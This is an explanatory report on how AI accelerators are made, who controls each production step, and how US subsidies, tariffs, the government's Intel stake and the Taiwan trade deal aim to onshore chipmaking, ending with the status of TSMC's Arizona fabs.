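# Onshoring Advanced Chip Factories and the Governance of AI Computing Power

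## How an AI chip is made and who controls each step

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip for training and running AI models. The largest data centers hold tens of thousands or more, and the supply of accelerators limits how big a model a company can train and how many people can use it. American companies design most accelerators. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan, with machines from the Netherlands, materials from Japan and memory from South Korea. The US government is using subsidies, tariffs and trade deals to bring some of that production to the United States, most visibly at TSMC's site in Arizona. Replacing imports by moving production into a country or building new capacity there is called onshoring.

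People who want to regulate AI are also interested in chip production. Compute governance means influencing AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computing power ("compute") it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists export controls on AI chips, subsidies for domestic chipmaking and mandatory reports of very large training runs among the existing forms of compute governance. Securing chips and using them to govern AI both require knowing the chokepoints, the essential production steps that few suppliers can perform.

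### Design

An accelerator starts as a design file that specifies billions of transistors and their wiring. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators for sale. Google designs its TPU chips and Amazon its Trainium chips primarily for their own data centers, and Huawei designs the Ascend series in China. Google has a long-standing design partner in Broadcom, and Amazon uses Marvell and Alchip, according to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's dataset on chip components. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon don't own fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers.

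That division of labor is younger than the industry. Through the 1970s, engineers drew layouts by hand to suit one company's manufacturing process, so a design for one fab was useless in another. The essay *The Geography of Compute* traces the change to 1979, when Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published simplified design rules that did not depend on a particular process. Design software developed around those rules, and companies could then send their designs out to be manufactured. In 1987, Taiwan's government put about $100 million into TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs).

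Nvidia leads the design step. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (January 2026) gives it more than 60% of the computing power of all AI chips, with Google and Amazon holding most of the rest. Calculating these shares requires converting different chips to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip of 2023 and 2024, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. The peak figures are specifications, and real performance can differ. Sastry and colleagues cite a share above 90% for Nvidia, which covers only data center GPUs (graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells) and excludes Google's and Amazon's products.

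### Lithography and fabrication

Manufacturing begins with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Japanese companies supply many of the wafers and much of the tooling. *The Geography of Compute* estimates that they also supply roughly half of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print a pattern on silicon.

In lithography, a machine prints the pattern by projecting light from a patterned mask onto the coated wafer. The light changes the photoresist wherever it lands, a developer washes part of the coating away, and other machines etch the uncovered areas or deposit new material in them. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, building transistors first and then layers of wiring above them. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV)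 machines use 13.5 nanometers.

Only ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It builds about forty a year, mainly for three customers, and sells them for more than $200 million each. The technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues mention the view that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though significantly less efficiently. This possibility matters mainly for China, which cannot buy the machines.

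Chipmakers name each generation of their technology, or process node, with a number, such as N5, N3 or N2. The number once referred to the smallest feature on the chip. It is now only a label, though a smaller number still means a more advanced process. For example, Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips use a process from TSMC's N5 family that TSMC sells as "4 nm". From here on, "leading edge" means the newest nodes in volume production and those just behind them, which are used to make AI chips.

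TSMC dominates chip fabrication, but its measured share depends on how the market is defined. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% of foundry revenue for the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. That is up from 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects only 44% for 2026 because IDC's market definition also includes companies that make chips of their own design.

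None of those figures isolates the leading edge, which is the part that matters for AI. The figure usually quoted for it is 90%, but sources differ on what that covers. Sastry and colleagues trace one version to 2020, when it covered only manufacturing for outside customers at nodes of 10 nm and below. Epoch AI points out that analysts' current versions may include 7 nm capacity, which today's best accelerators do not use. For 5 nm and below, Epoch AI assumes a range of 85% to 95%, centered on 90%. A range seems right, because the figure is an informed guess about capacity and nobody outside the companies has the data to do much better.

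TSMC's rivals have comparable technology. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, with TSMC's first not expected until the third. But releasing one product does not show that a company can make large volumes for outside customers at a good price, and Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell in the next quarter.

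AI chips also account for a small share of these fabs' output. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025 (logic chips compute, while memory chips store data). Phones, PCs and networking equipment take most of the rest. Apple alone probably uses more wafers from TSMC's N3 family than all four AI designers combined. When wafers run short, AI companies can therefore outbid phone makers, an option they lack at other steps.

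### From a wafer to working chips

A finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles. Each one, cut out, is a die. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies on a round wafer:

dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, which assumes that no silicon is wasted. The second term corrects for the rectangular dies that are unusable because the wafer's round edge cuts through them. It divides the wafer's circumference, πd, by the diagonal of a square die, √(2S).

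Dies for AI accelerators are very large, close to the biggest area a lithography machine can expose at once. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 800 mm²:

70,686/800 − 942.5/40 = 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8

The wafer holds about 64 whole dies. More than a quarter of the theoretical maximum is lost at the rim, a loss that would be much smaller for phone chips, which have smaller dies. Epoch AI also allows for an unusable 3 mm border, which lowers the count to about 61.

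Not all of those dies work. After fabrication, technicians test each die with probes and then saw the wafer into individual dies. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks. The share of dies that pass is the yield. At an illustrative yield of 70%, about 45 of the 64 dies pass. Many accelerators now combine more than one large die in a package, as Nvidia's Blackwell generation does. At two dies each, the wafer supplies about 22 accelerators.

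Yield is the least certain part of this calculation. Epoch AI puts typical yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, and they fall as dies grow, since a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. Across that range, the same wafer supplies 16 to 27 accelerators. One fab can therefore deliver over 50% more accelerators than another with the same machines and wafer count. When a company announces a new plant's capacity in wafers per month, that figure does not account for this difference.

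A million two-die accelerators need roughly 45,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 576,000 wafers of its 5 nm family in the last quarter of 2025, so the logic dies for a million accelerators would have taken about 8% of that quarter's output. At Epoch's median price of $18,500 for a 4 nm wafer, the logic dies in each accelerator cost around $840. Accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, and the difference includes the designer's profit and the cost of other components, above all memory.

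### Memory and packaging

A processor that can perform trillions of operations a second sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) addresses this by stacking memory dies and placing the stacks right beside the processor. Each generation of accelerators carries more HBM: 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100, 141 in the H200 and 288 in the B300. As a result, memory has become the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the share for logic dies stayed near 13 or 14%.

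Three companies make HBM, SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the figures are rounded). A year earlier SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so their shares can change fast. The table lists no other company in either year.

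Packaging then joins logic and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board. The interposer sits on a substrate that connects the package to the outside. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. A failure at this stage is expensive because the manufacturer must throw away logic dies and memory that had already passed their own tests. Epoch AI estimates that 95 to 99% of packages survive in the older, simpler version of CoWoS. The survival rate for the Blackwell version started lower and has improved.

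Almost every high-end accelerator is packaged with TSMC's CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Intel hopes to provide one with its EMIB technology, which uses small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. In *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), Counterpoint Research sees an opening for credible alternatives because of CoWoS's thick packages, scrap costs and limited capacity. In 2025 the four American designers took about 87% of all CoWoS capacity, and Nvidia alone took 58.5%.

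The step that limits production has changed. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, when the four designers were using 98 or 99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC raised that capacity from around 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to around 66,000 a year later, and the shortage eased. Zeng reports a target of 125,000 wafers a month. Meanwhile, memory became scarcer. By the last quarter of 2025 the same four companies were using 97% of the world's HBM, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. It also expects leading-edge logic to become a more serious constraint as Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to 3 nm. By the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity at 3, 4 and 5 nm.

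Finished accelerators go onto circuit boards with power supplies and network connections, and the boards go into servers, which fill racks in a data center. Ownership of computing power is also concentrated, though less than chip production is. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that Google held the most of any company, largely because of its own TPUs.

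### Why newcomers are slow to arrive

Several of these steps earn enormous profits, which in most industries would attract competitors, but the obvious obstacle is the cost of entry. One EUV machine costs more than $200 million, and a leading-edge fab needs many. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reported that Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK hynix, had budgeted about $45 billion for two memory plants in New York State before canceling them. Those plants would have made flash memory, which is used for storage and is less demanding to make than an AI chip. HBM is now so scarce that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

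Construction takes years even when the builder is the market leader and has the money. SK hynix broke ground on a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana in August 2026 and aims for mass production in the second half of 2029, about three years later, even though the plant doesn't include a fab. TSMC's Arizona project fell years behind schedule.

Intel's history suggests that know-how is a harder problem than either. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, Intel was the most advanced chipmaker, a full generation ahead of its rivals. Then it had trouble with its 10 nm process around 2015 and stayed on 14 nm for years. *The Geography of Compute* attributes this partly to Intel's decision not to invest early in EUV. Intel lost its lead despite having the cash, the engineers and decades of practice. Much of the knowledge needed to run a fab is in the habits of thousands of engineers who have tuned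 hundreds of process steps against one another, and some of it has never been written down. A new entrant has to build this knowledge by trial and error, paying for the bad wafers along the way.

Nvidia will not put memory into an accelerator until the memory has passed Nvidia's qualification tests, and experience does not guarantee a pass. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that problems with data signals delayed customers' approval of HBM4 from SK hynix, then the leader in HBM. Volume production slipped to the third quarter of 2026, and the company switched some of its capacity to ordinary memory. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from regional export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue that quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, though the true figures may differ. Qualification adds to the shortage of capacity and is hardest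 on suppliers that have no record with the customer. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* goes further and argues that certification replaced capacity as the main limit on AI chips in the first half of 2026. That looks overstated, with TSMC's fabs fully booked and memory sold out.

All of these obstacles are lower for companies already in the market. TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity by about 70% in one year, while no outsider managed to offer a substitute in volume. So far, growth in demand has led existing suppliers to expand more than it has brought in new ones.

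### Concentration by firm, by place and by legal reach

People often call the chip supply chain "concentrated" without specifying whether they mean that a few firms perform a step, that the step happens in a few places, or that a single government can regulate it. The table shows the first two kinds of concentration for the main steps.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Main location | Estimate from |
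|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, over 60% of AI computing power | United States | *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* |
| Photoresist | Japanese firms, roughly half | Japan | *The Geography of Compute* |
| EUV machines | ASML, all | Netherlands | *The Geography of Compute* |
| Logic wafers, 5 nm and below | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea | Counterpoint Research |
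| Packaging of high-end accelerators | TSMC, virtually all | Taiwan | Epoch AI |

Concentration by firm exposes buyers to one company's mistakes, prices and choice of customers. If TSMC mishandled a process node as Intel did, every designer in the first row would suffer at once, wherever its fabs were. Concentration by place exposes buyers to earthquakes, blockades and wars. Taiwan has both kinds of concentration, which is why people confuse them, but they need different remedies. If Nvidia moved a large order from TSMC to Samsung's plants in South Korea, it would depend less on one firm, but the United States would still import the chips from East Asia.

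Legal reach is a government's power to bind a firm or product by law, whatever the firm's nationality and wherever the factory stands. SK hynix, a Korean company, needs American-made equipment to expand its memory plant in Dalian, China. Shipping that equipment requires a US license, which Washington has not granted. According to Lee, this is why Solidigm gave up the two New York plants, since it had counted on revenue from Dalian to help finance them.

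In December 2024, just before new US export controls took effect, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers. The controls then largely closed the Chinese HBM market to Samsung, a Korean company. Epoch AI could not trace 36% of the world's HBM to the four American chip designers in the last quarter of 2024. That share fell to 15% in the next quarter. Estimation error may explain part of the drop, but its timing and direction fit reports of Chinese stockpiling.

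Of the three kinds of concentration, TSMC's Arizona plant reduces concentration by place but not by firm. Some leading-edge wafers now come from Phoenix, and a blockade of Taiwan would not directly stop the machines there. But TSMC owns the plant and runs its own processes in it, so a wafer from Phoenix counts toward the company's 90% share just as one from Taiwan does. The lithography machines still come from Veldhoven, and most of the memory still comes from Korea. SK hynix's plant in Indiana will similarly move some HBM packaging to the United States but leave the number of HBM makers at three.

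The effect of onshoring on legal reach is harder to judge. A factory in the United States is subject to American courts, inspectors and emergency powers in a way that a factory in Taiwan is not. But TSMC is still headquartered in Taiwan, under Taiwanese law, and the US government could already restrict what foreign chipmakers sold, and to whom, before TSMC's Phoenix factory produced its first wafer.

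## How governments bring chip factories home: subsidies, tariffs and state ownership

TSMC built its business on making chips in Taiwan, where it can do so more cheaply than anywhere else. A government that wants some of that production at home has to change the company's incentives. Subsidies lower the cost of a domestic factory, and tariffs (taxes on imports) raise the cost of supplying the market from abroad. A government can also buy shares in a chipmaker, which gives it some influence over how the company uses its factories. The United States has used all three measures since 2022. How strong they need to be depends on how much more a factory costs in the United States than in Taiwan.

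### The cost gap

Published estimates of the extra cost of making chips onshore run from under 10% to 100%. The highest come from Morris Chang, TSMC's founder. Huang, in *Onshoring Semiconductor Production*, reports Chang's claim about an older TSMC plant in the Portland area and his warning about how moving production would affect chip prices. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association compared whole fabs in 2020. In 2025, G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights compared single wafers, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, gave a customer's view. TSMC's finance chief spoke in 2023 about construction costs alone.

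| Estimate from | What it compares | US cost relative to Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Chips from TSMC's older plant near Portland | 50% higher |
| Chang | Chips after a shift of production to the US | Up to double |
| Boston Consulting Group | Building and running a new fab for ten years | About 30% higher |
| Su | What AMD pays for chips from Arizona | 5% to 20% higher |
| Hutcheson | Processing one wafer in Arizona | Less than 10% higher |
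| TSMC | Constructing the building | Four to five times as high |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that a fab in Taiwan costs $20 billion: $16 billion for machines and $4 billion for the building. The machines cost the same in Arizona, because toolmakers sell worldwide. If the building costs four times as much, the American fab costs $32 billion, or 60% more. But accountants spread these sums over years of use, a charge known as depreciation. Assume five years for machines and twenty for buildings:

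Taiwan: 16/5 + 4/20 = $3.4 billion a year

Arizona: 16/5 + 16/20 = $4.0 billion a year

If chemicals, power, wages and repairs add another $3.4 billion in each place, the totals are $6.8 billion and $7.4 billion. A wafer from Arizona then costs 9% more, close to Hutcheson's figure, even though the building cost four times as much.

A wafer from the new Arizona fab costs about twice as much as one from a Taiwanese fab that opened six years ago. Nearly all of the difference comes from the age of the equipment. The older fab's machines are paid off, so it costs only $3.6 billion a year to run. TSMC faces a similar comparison when an order for 4 nm chips moves to Phoenix, because it opened its first 5 nm fab in Taiwan in 2020.

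Scale has a similar effect, because a half-empty fab has the same depreciation as a full one. If the Arizona fab in this example ran at 70% of capacity and a new Taiwanese fab ran full, the gap would widen from 9% to about 34%. TSMC's suppliers also cluster around its Taiwanese sites, which Huang says lowers costs and speeds up repairs. Hutcheson put labor below 2% of the cost of a wafer, so even doubling wages would raise that cost by less than 2%, though a shortage of trained staff can slow construction and reduce output in the first years. Boston Consulting Group attributed 40 to 70% of the gap to incentives that other governments offered and the United States did not.

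Even in Chang's worst case, doubling the $840 cost of an AI accelerator's logic dies would add less than 3% to its $30,000 price, which buyers could easily pay. The harder problem is that TSMC must spend billions more on the fab before it sells anything.

### Grants, loans and the tax credit

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the main American subsidy for chip factories. Huang puts its fund for building and expanding them at $39 billion. The government uses part of the fund for grants and part to support loans. A separate tax credit refunds a share of what a company spends on a plant and its equipment.

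TSMC's award consists of up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans toward three fabs that the company expected to cost more than $65 billion. NIST, the standards agency that houses the CHIPS program, explains on its *TSMC Arizona* page that the government releases grant money as TSMC reaches construction, production and commercial milestones, so the company would receive only part of it for a partly built fab. TSMC also agreed not to buy back its own shares for five years, with some exceptions.

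The grant covers about 10% of the $65 billion. The tax credit is worth more but gets far less attention. Congress set it at 25% and in 2025 raised it to 35% for plants that enter service after that year. If all of the $65 billion qualified, the credit would be worth between $16 billion and $23 billion. In the illustration above, a 35% credit cuts the price of the American fab from $32 billion to $20.8 billion, nearly the same as the Taiwanese one before Taiwan's own incentives. As enacted, the credit covers only projects that start construction by the end of 2026, which gives companies a reason to break ground early. TSMC began the fifth phase of its Arizona site on December 4, 2026.

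The act also bars recipients from materially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. The Commerce Department's 2023 rules allow existing advanced plants there to grow by no more than 5%, and older-generation plants by no more than 10%. The government can take back the whole award from a company that breaks these limits. A firm with large plants in China therefore has to weigh an American grant against the growth it would give up there over the decade.

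That restriction is separate from the export licenses that SK hynix needs for its plant in Dalian, but both come from the same effort to build up American chipmaking while holding back China's. An industry official told Lee that Korean chipmakers look likely to be "squeezed" between the two goals. Solidigm's New York plants were canceled because of the effort to hold back China.

The CHIPS Act probably explains only part of TSMC's investment in the United States. It cannot explain the company's decision to come to Phoenix, because TSMC bought its land there in 2020, two years before the act passed, according to Newsday's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026). The subsidy probably did help the project grow from one fab to three by the time of the award. The biggest increases came later, without a matching increase in the grant. By December 2026, TSMC had pledged to invest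 $265 billion in the United States, about forty times its grant.

The other logic chipmakers to win large awards were Intel, with about $7.9 billion, and Samsung, with about $4.7 billion. Huang lists the preliminary figures of $8.5 billion and $6.4 billion. The Biden administration wanted the United States to make 20% of the world's leading-edge chips by 2030. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, and Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, suggested that this first round of money would not be enough. Huang points out that TSMC's capital spending in a single year nearly equals the act's entire manufacturing fund.

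### The government as Intel's shareholder

In August 2025 the US government became one of Intel's largest shareholders. It bought 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, paying $8.9 billion for a stake of just under 10%. It used money it had already committed to Intel. About $5.7 billion came from CHIPS grants that Intel had not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. Before the deal, Intel had received $2.2 billion in grants.

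The share purchase gave Intel the cash without the building milestones it had to meet to be paid under a grant. In return, the government received shares whose value rises or falls with the company's. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

Under the one term that affects the factories, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's holding in its foundry business falls below 51%. Investors had pressed Intel for years to separate its factories from its chip design business. The option makes a sale more expensive for the other shareholders by diluting their stakes at what could be a very low price.

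The government's stake in Intel is the one American measure aimed directly at the concentration of advanced chipmaking in one firm, since it supports a possible American-owned rival to TSMC. But Intel lacked large outside customers for its most advanced processes, and the government cannot supply them as a shareholder. It could push chip designers toward Intel through tariffs or export licenses, but it would then be using its regulatory powers to raise the value of its own shares. Critics of the deal worried that it would do this. Defenders answered that taxpayers who carry the risk of a rescue should share in any gain.

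### Japan and the European Union

Japan has spent heavily on two projects. It promised about ¥1.2 trillion (roughly $8 billion) to a TSMC-led venture in Kumamoto, whose first plant opened on schedule in 2024 and makes older-generation chips for cars and cameras. By 2025 it had also committed some ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, a new company that has never produced chips in volume but aims to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2027. A law passed in 2025 allows the state to buy Rapidus shares. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 is meant to mobilize €43 billion of public and private money, but most of the public share comes from national governments, which need the European Commission's approval for each subsidy. Germany is putting €5 billion into a TSMC-led plant in Dresden, also for older chips. In 2025 Intel dropped plans for a far more advanced plant in Magdeburg, for which Germany had offered about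 €10 billion. The EU aims to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, a target its own auditors called very unlikely in 2025, citing a forecast of 11.7%. Japan has moved faster and been more willing to bet on single companies, but neither program has yet led to a fab that makes AI chips in volume.

### The January 2026 duty

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department began investigating chips under this law in April 2025 and reported in December. On January 14, 2026, President Trump signed a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips starting the next day. According to the proclamation, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures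 only about 10% of what it needs.

The duty is much narrower than a "25% chip tariff" sounds. It exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the commerce secretary can add other uses. It also covers only chips within two bands of performance, which the law firm White & Case sets out in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The measure is "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operand. For Nvidia's H200 at 8-bit precision:

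1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The first band runs from 14,000 to 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800, falls within it. The second band is even narrower and covers AMD's MI325X. White & Case infer that the government was targeting units of these two products that pass through the United States for testing before sale to China. The duty effectively collects a 25% cut of those sales and gives chipmakers almost no reason to build a fab in Arizona.

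Press coverage overstates how many chips escape the duty because of the data center exemption. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, says the exemption is why importers paid little or no duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. But Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 on the same measure, far above both bands, so it would escape the duty even without the exemption. Ending the exemption would tax H200s bound for American data centers, but the president would also have to widen the bands to tax the chips that those data centers now mostly buy.

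The proclamation allows for a second phase of tariffs. The commerce secretary had recommended that this phase follow trade negotiations and combine "significant" tariffs on a broad range of chips with an offset program for companies that invest in American production. The secretary was also due to give the president an update on data center chips by July 1, but the department had not published it by the end of August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad tariff was coming and that companies committed to US manufacturing would be exempt (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). South Korea's presidential office replied the next day that the details were not final (The Korea Times, *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's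 remarks*, 2026).

In early December the wider tariff was still only a threat. Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. Lee links this to a proposal for duties of up to 25% on Korean goods under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. The proposal singles out Korea's 70% share of the market for DRAM (ordinary working memory). But 안 (2026), in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*, reports that the official notice excludes semiconductors from these duties because Section 232 already covers them.

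### The deal with Taiwan

A day after the proclamation, the United States and Taiwan signed a trade deal that shows how the wider tariff might work. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI. Taiwan will also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, which are promises to repay lenders if a borrower fails. These should help TSMC's smaller suppliers borrow to follow it abroad. The two figures don't add up to $500 billion of investment, because the guarantees support investment that may already be in the first figure, and Taiwan pays nothing on them unless a loan goes bad. TSMC alone has pledged more than $250 billion, some of it before the deal.

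In return, Taiwanese chipmakers that build in the United States will get quotas free of any future Section 232 duty on chips. During construction, a company may import 2.5 times the capacity it plans to add. Once the plant is finished, the multiple falls to 1.5. For a plant with a planned capacity of 100,000 wafers a year:

| Wafers per year | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
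| Made in the US plant | 0 | 100,000 |
| Imported duty-free | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Total without duty | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The total doesn't change, because American wafers replace the imports that lose their exemption. The quota makes a tariff much more powerful as an incentive to build. Let t be the duty and g the extra cost of an American wafer, both as shares of the import price. A company that supplies 250,000 wafers to American customers gains from building the plant if

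100,000(1 + g) + 150,000 < 250,000(1 + t)

which simplifies to g < 2.5t. With a 25% duty, the plant pays off even if its wafers cost 62% more than Taiwanese ones. Without the quota the condition would be g < t, and the plant would pay off only up to a gap of 25%. Most of the estimates in the first table fall below 62%, though the formula assumes that TSMC bears the whole duty and can fill the plant.

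The quota gives the company a reason to build slowly, because it can import its full 250,000 wafers duty-free while the plant is under construction, without making anything in America. The terms refer to an "approved construction period", so the strength of this incentive depends heavily on how strict the approval is. It is also unclear who would use the quota, since most of TSMC's chips reach the United States inside servers and phones that other companies assembled and import. The fact sheet doesn't settle this, and the law firm Thompson Hine noted that the two governments had not released the full text in January.

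The deal capped general tariffs at 15%, but the duties it referred to later lost their legal basis. Washington replaced them under other laws, and Taiwan's rate was 10% in July, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026). A fuller agreement followed in February, which Taiwan had to submit to its legislature, according to the USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Shu (2026) reported in *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains* that the tariff cuts Taiwan had planned for American cars were still stalled in the legislature in July.

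The chip quota survived because it rests on Section 232, but it offers relief from a tariff that does not yet exist. In June, Taiwan's Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun asked Washington to settle the quotas and the list of exemptions before imposing the tariff, and hoped it would come as late as possible, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

### Do tariffs bring factories or raise costs?

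Trump credits tariffs with moving chipmakers out of Taiwan and predicted in July that 40 to 60% of chipmaking would be in the United States by the time his term ends in January 2029, as reported in TechNews' *川普再提台灣，稱卸任前 40% 至 60% 晶片製造落腳美國* (2026). There is a decent argument for the claim about tariffs, because a threatened tariff that exempts investors can change a company's plans before anyone pays it, and the quota arithmetic shows how strong the incentive could be. The timing also fits. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all agreed to large investments in the United States in deals that may spare them chip duties. In December, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion investment with Trump at the Phoenix site, according to Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*.

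Timing is weak evidence here, though, because demand for AI chips grew rapidly over the same period. TSMC had sold out its advanced capacity and needed new fabs somewhere, and its biggest customers are American. Tariff threats probably moved some of that expansion to Arizona and perhaps made the announcements larger and earlier, but they did not save Solidigm's plants in New York. The forecast of a 40% US share of world wafer fabrication by January 2029 is not realistic, because the share was below 10% in 2024 and fabs take years to build.

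Opponents argue that a tariff in force would fall mostly on data centers. Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, that applying the 25% rate to data centers would cost the American economy $90 billion a year, eliminate 243,000 jobs, and cancel, delay or send abroad roughly $450 billion of planned capacity. The group has an interest in a large number, and such job estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. But the direct cost alone would be substantial. If buyers had kept importing at the same rate, a 25% duty on the $143.2 billion of imports that Hsiao counted would have come to about $36 billion in six months.

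Buyers would have had little choice. The duty on a $30,000 accelerator would be $7,500, about nine times the added cost if its logic dies doubled in price, so buyers would switch to American-made accelerators if they could. They can't yet, because the memory comes mostly from South Korea and the packaging from Taiwan. Until American plants can do all of these steps in volume, a broad tariff on finished accelerators would raise money from data center owners without giving them a domestic product to buy. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who also doubt that tariffs alone can bring production back. The article appeared in China's state-run Global Times, which has an interest in criticizing US tariffs, but the arithmetic above supports the analysts' doubts.

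An exemption for companies that invest in the United States would soften the effect. Washington has already included one in its 15% duty on polysilicon, the raw material of wafers, which was due to begin on December 4 (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*). Chipmaking equipment would need a similar exemption, because the January proclamation raises the possibility of tariffs on it too and no American company makes a substitute for ASML's EUV machines. A 25% duty would add at least $50 million to the price of each EUV machine that TSMC installs in Phoenix.

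## What the Arizona factories make and what they lack

TSMC's site in north Phoenix has one working fab. A second building is finished and receiving machines, three more are at earlier stages of construction, and the others are only planned. The working fab makes dies for Nvidia's AI accelerators, among many other chips, but TSMC still sends AI dies to Taiwan for packaging. No American plant yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume.

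### The fabs one by one

| Fab | Process node | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Built, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | Early construction | No date |
| Fifth | Probably A14 or later | Ground broken December 4 | No date |
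| Sixth | Probably A14 or later | Planned | No date |
| Further fabs | 2 nm and below | Pledged in July 2026 | No date |

The first fab's N4 process belongs to the same N5 family that Nvidia uses for its Blackwell accelerators, and *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026) names Nvidia as a customer. Apple is probably a bigger one. According to *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026), Apple says the fab is making more than 100 million chips in 2026 for its products, including iPhones, iPads and watches. AMD has validated its fifth-generation EPYC chips in Phoenix, but these are general-purpose server processors, not accelerators.

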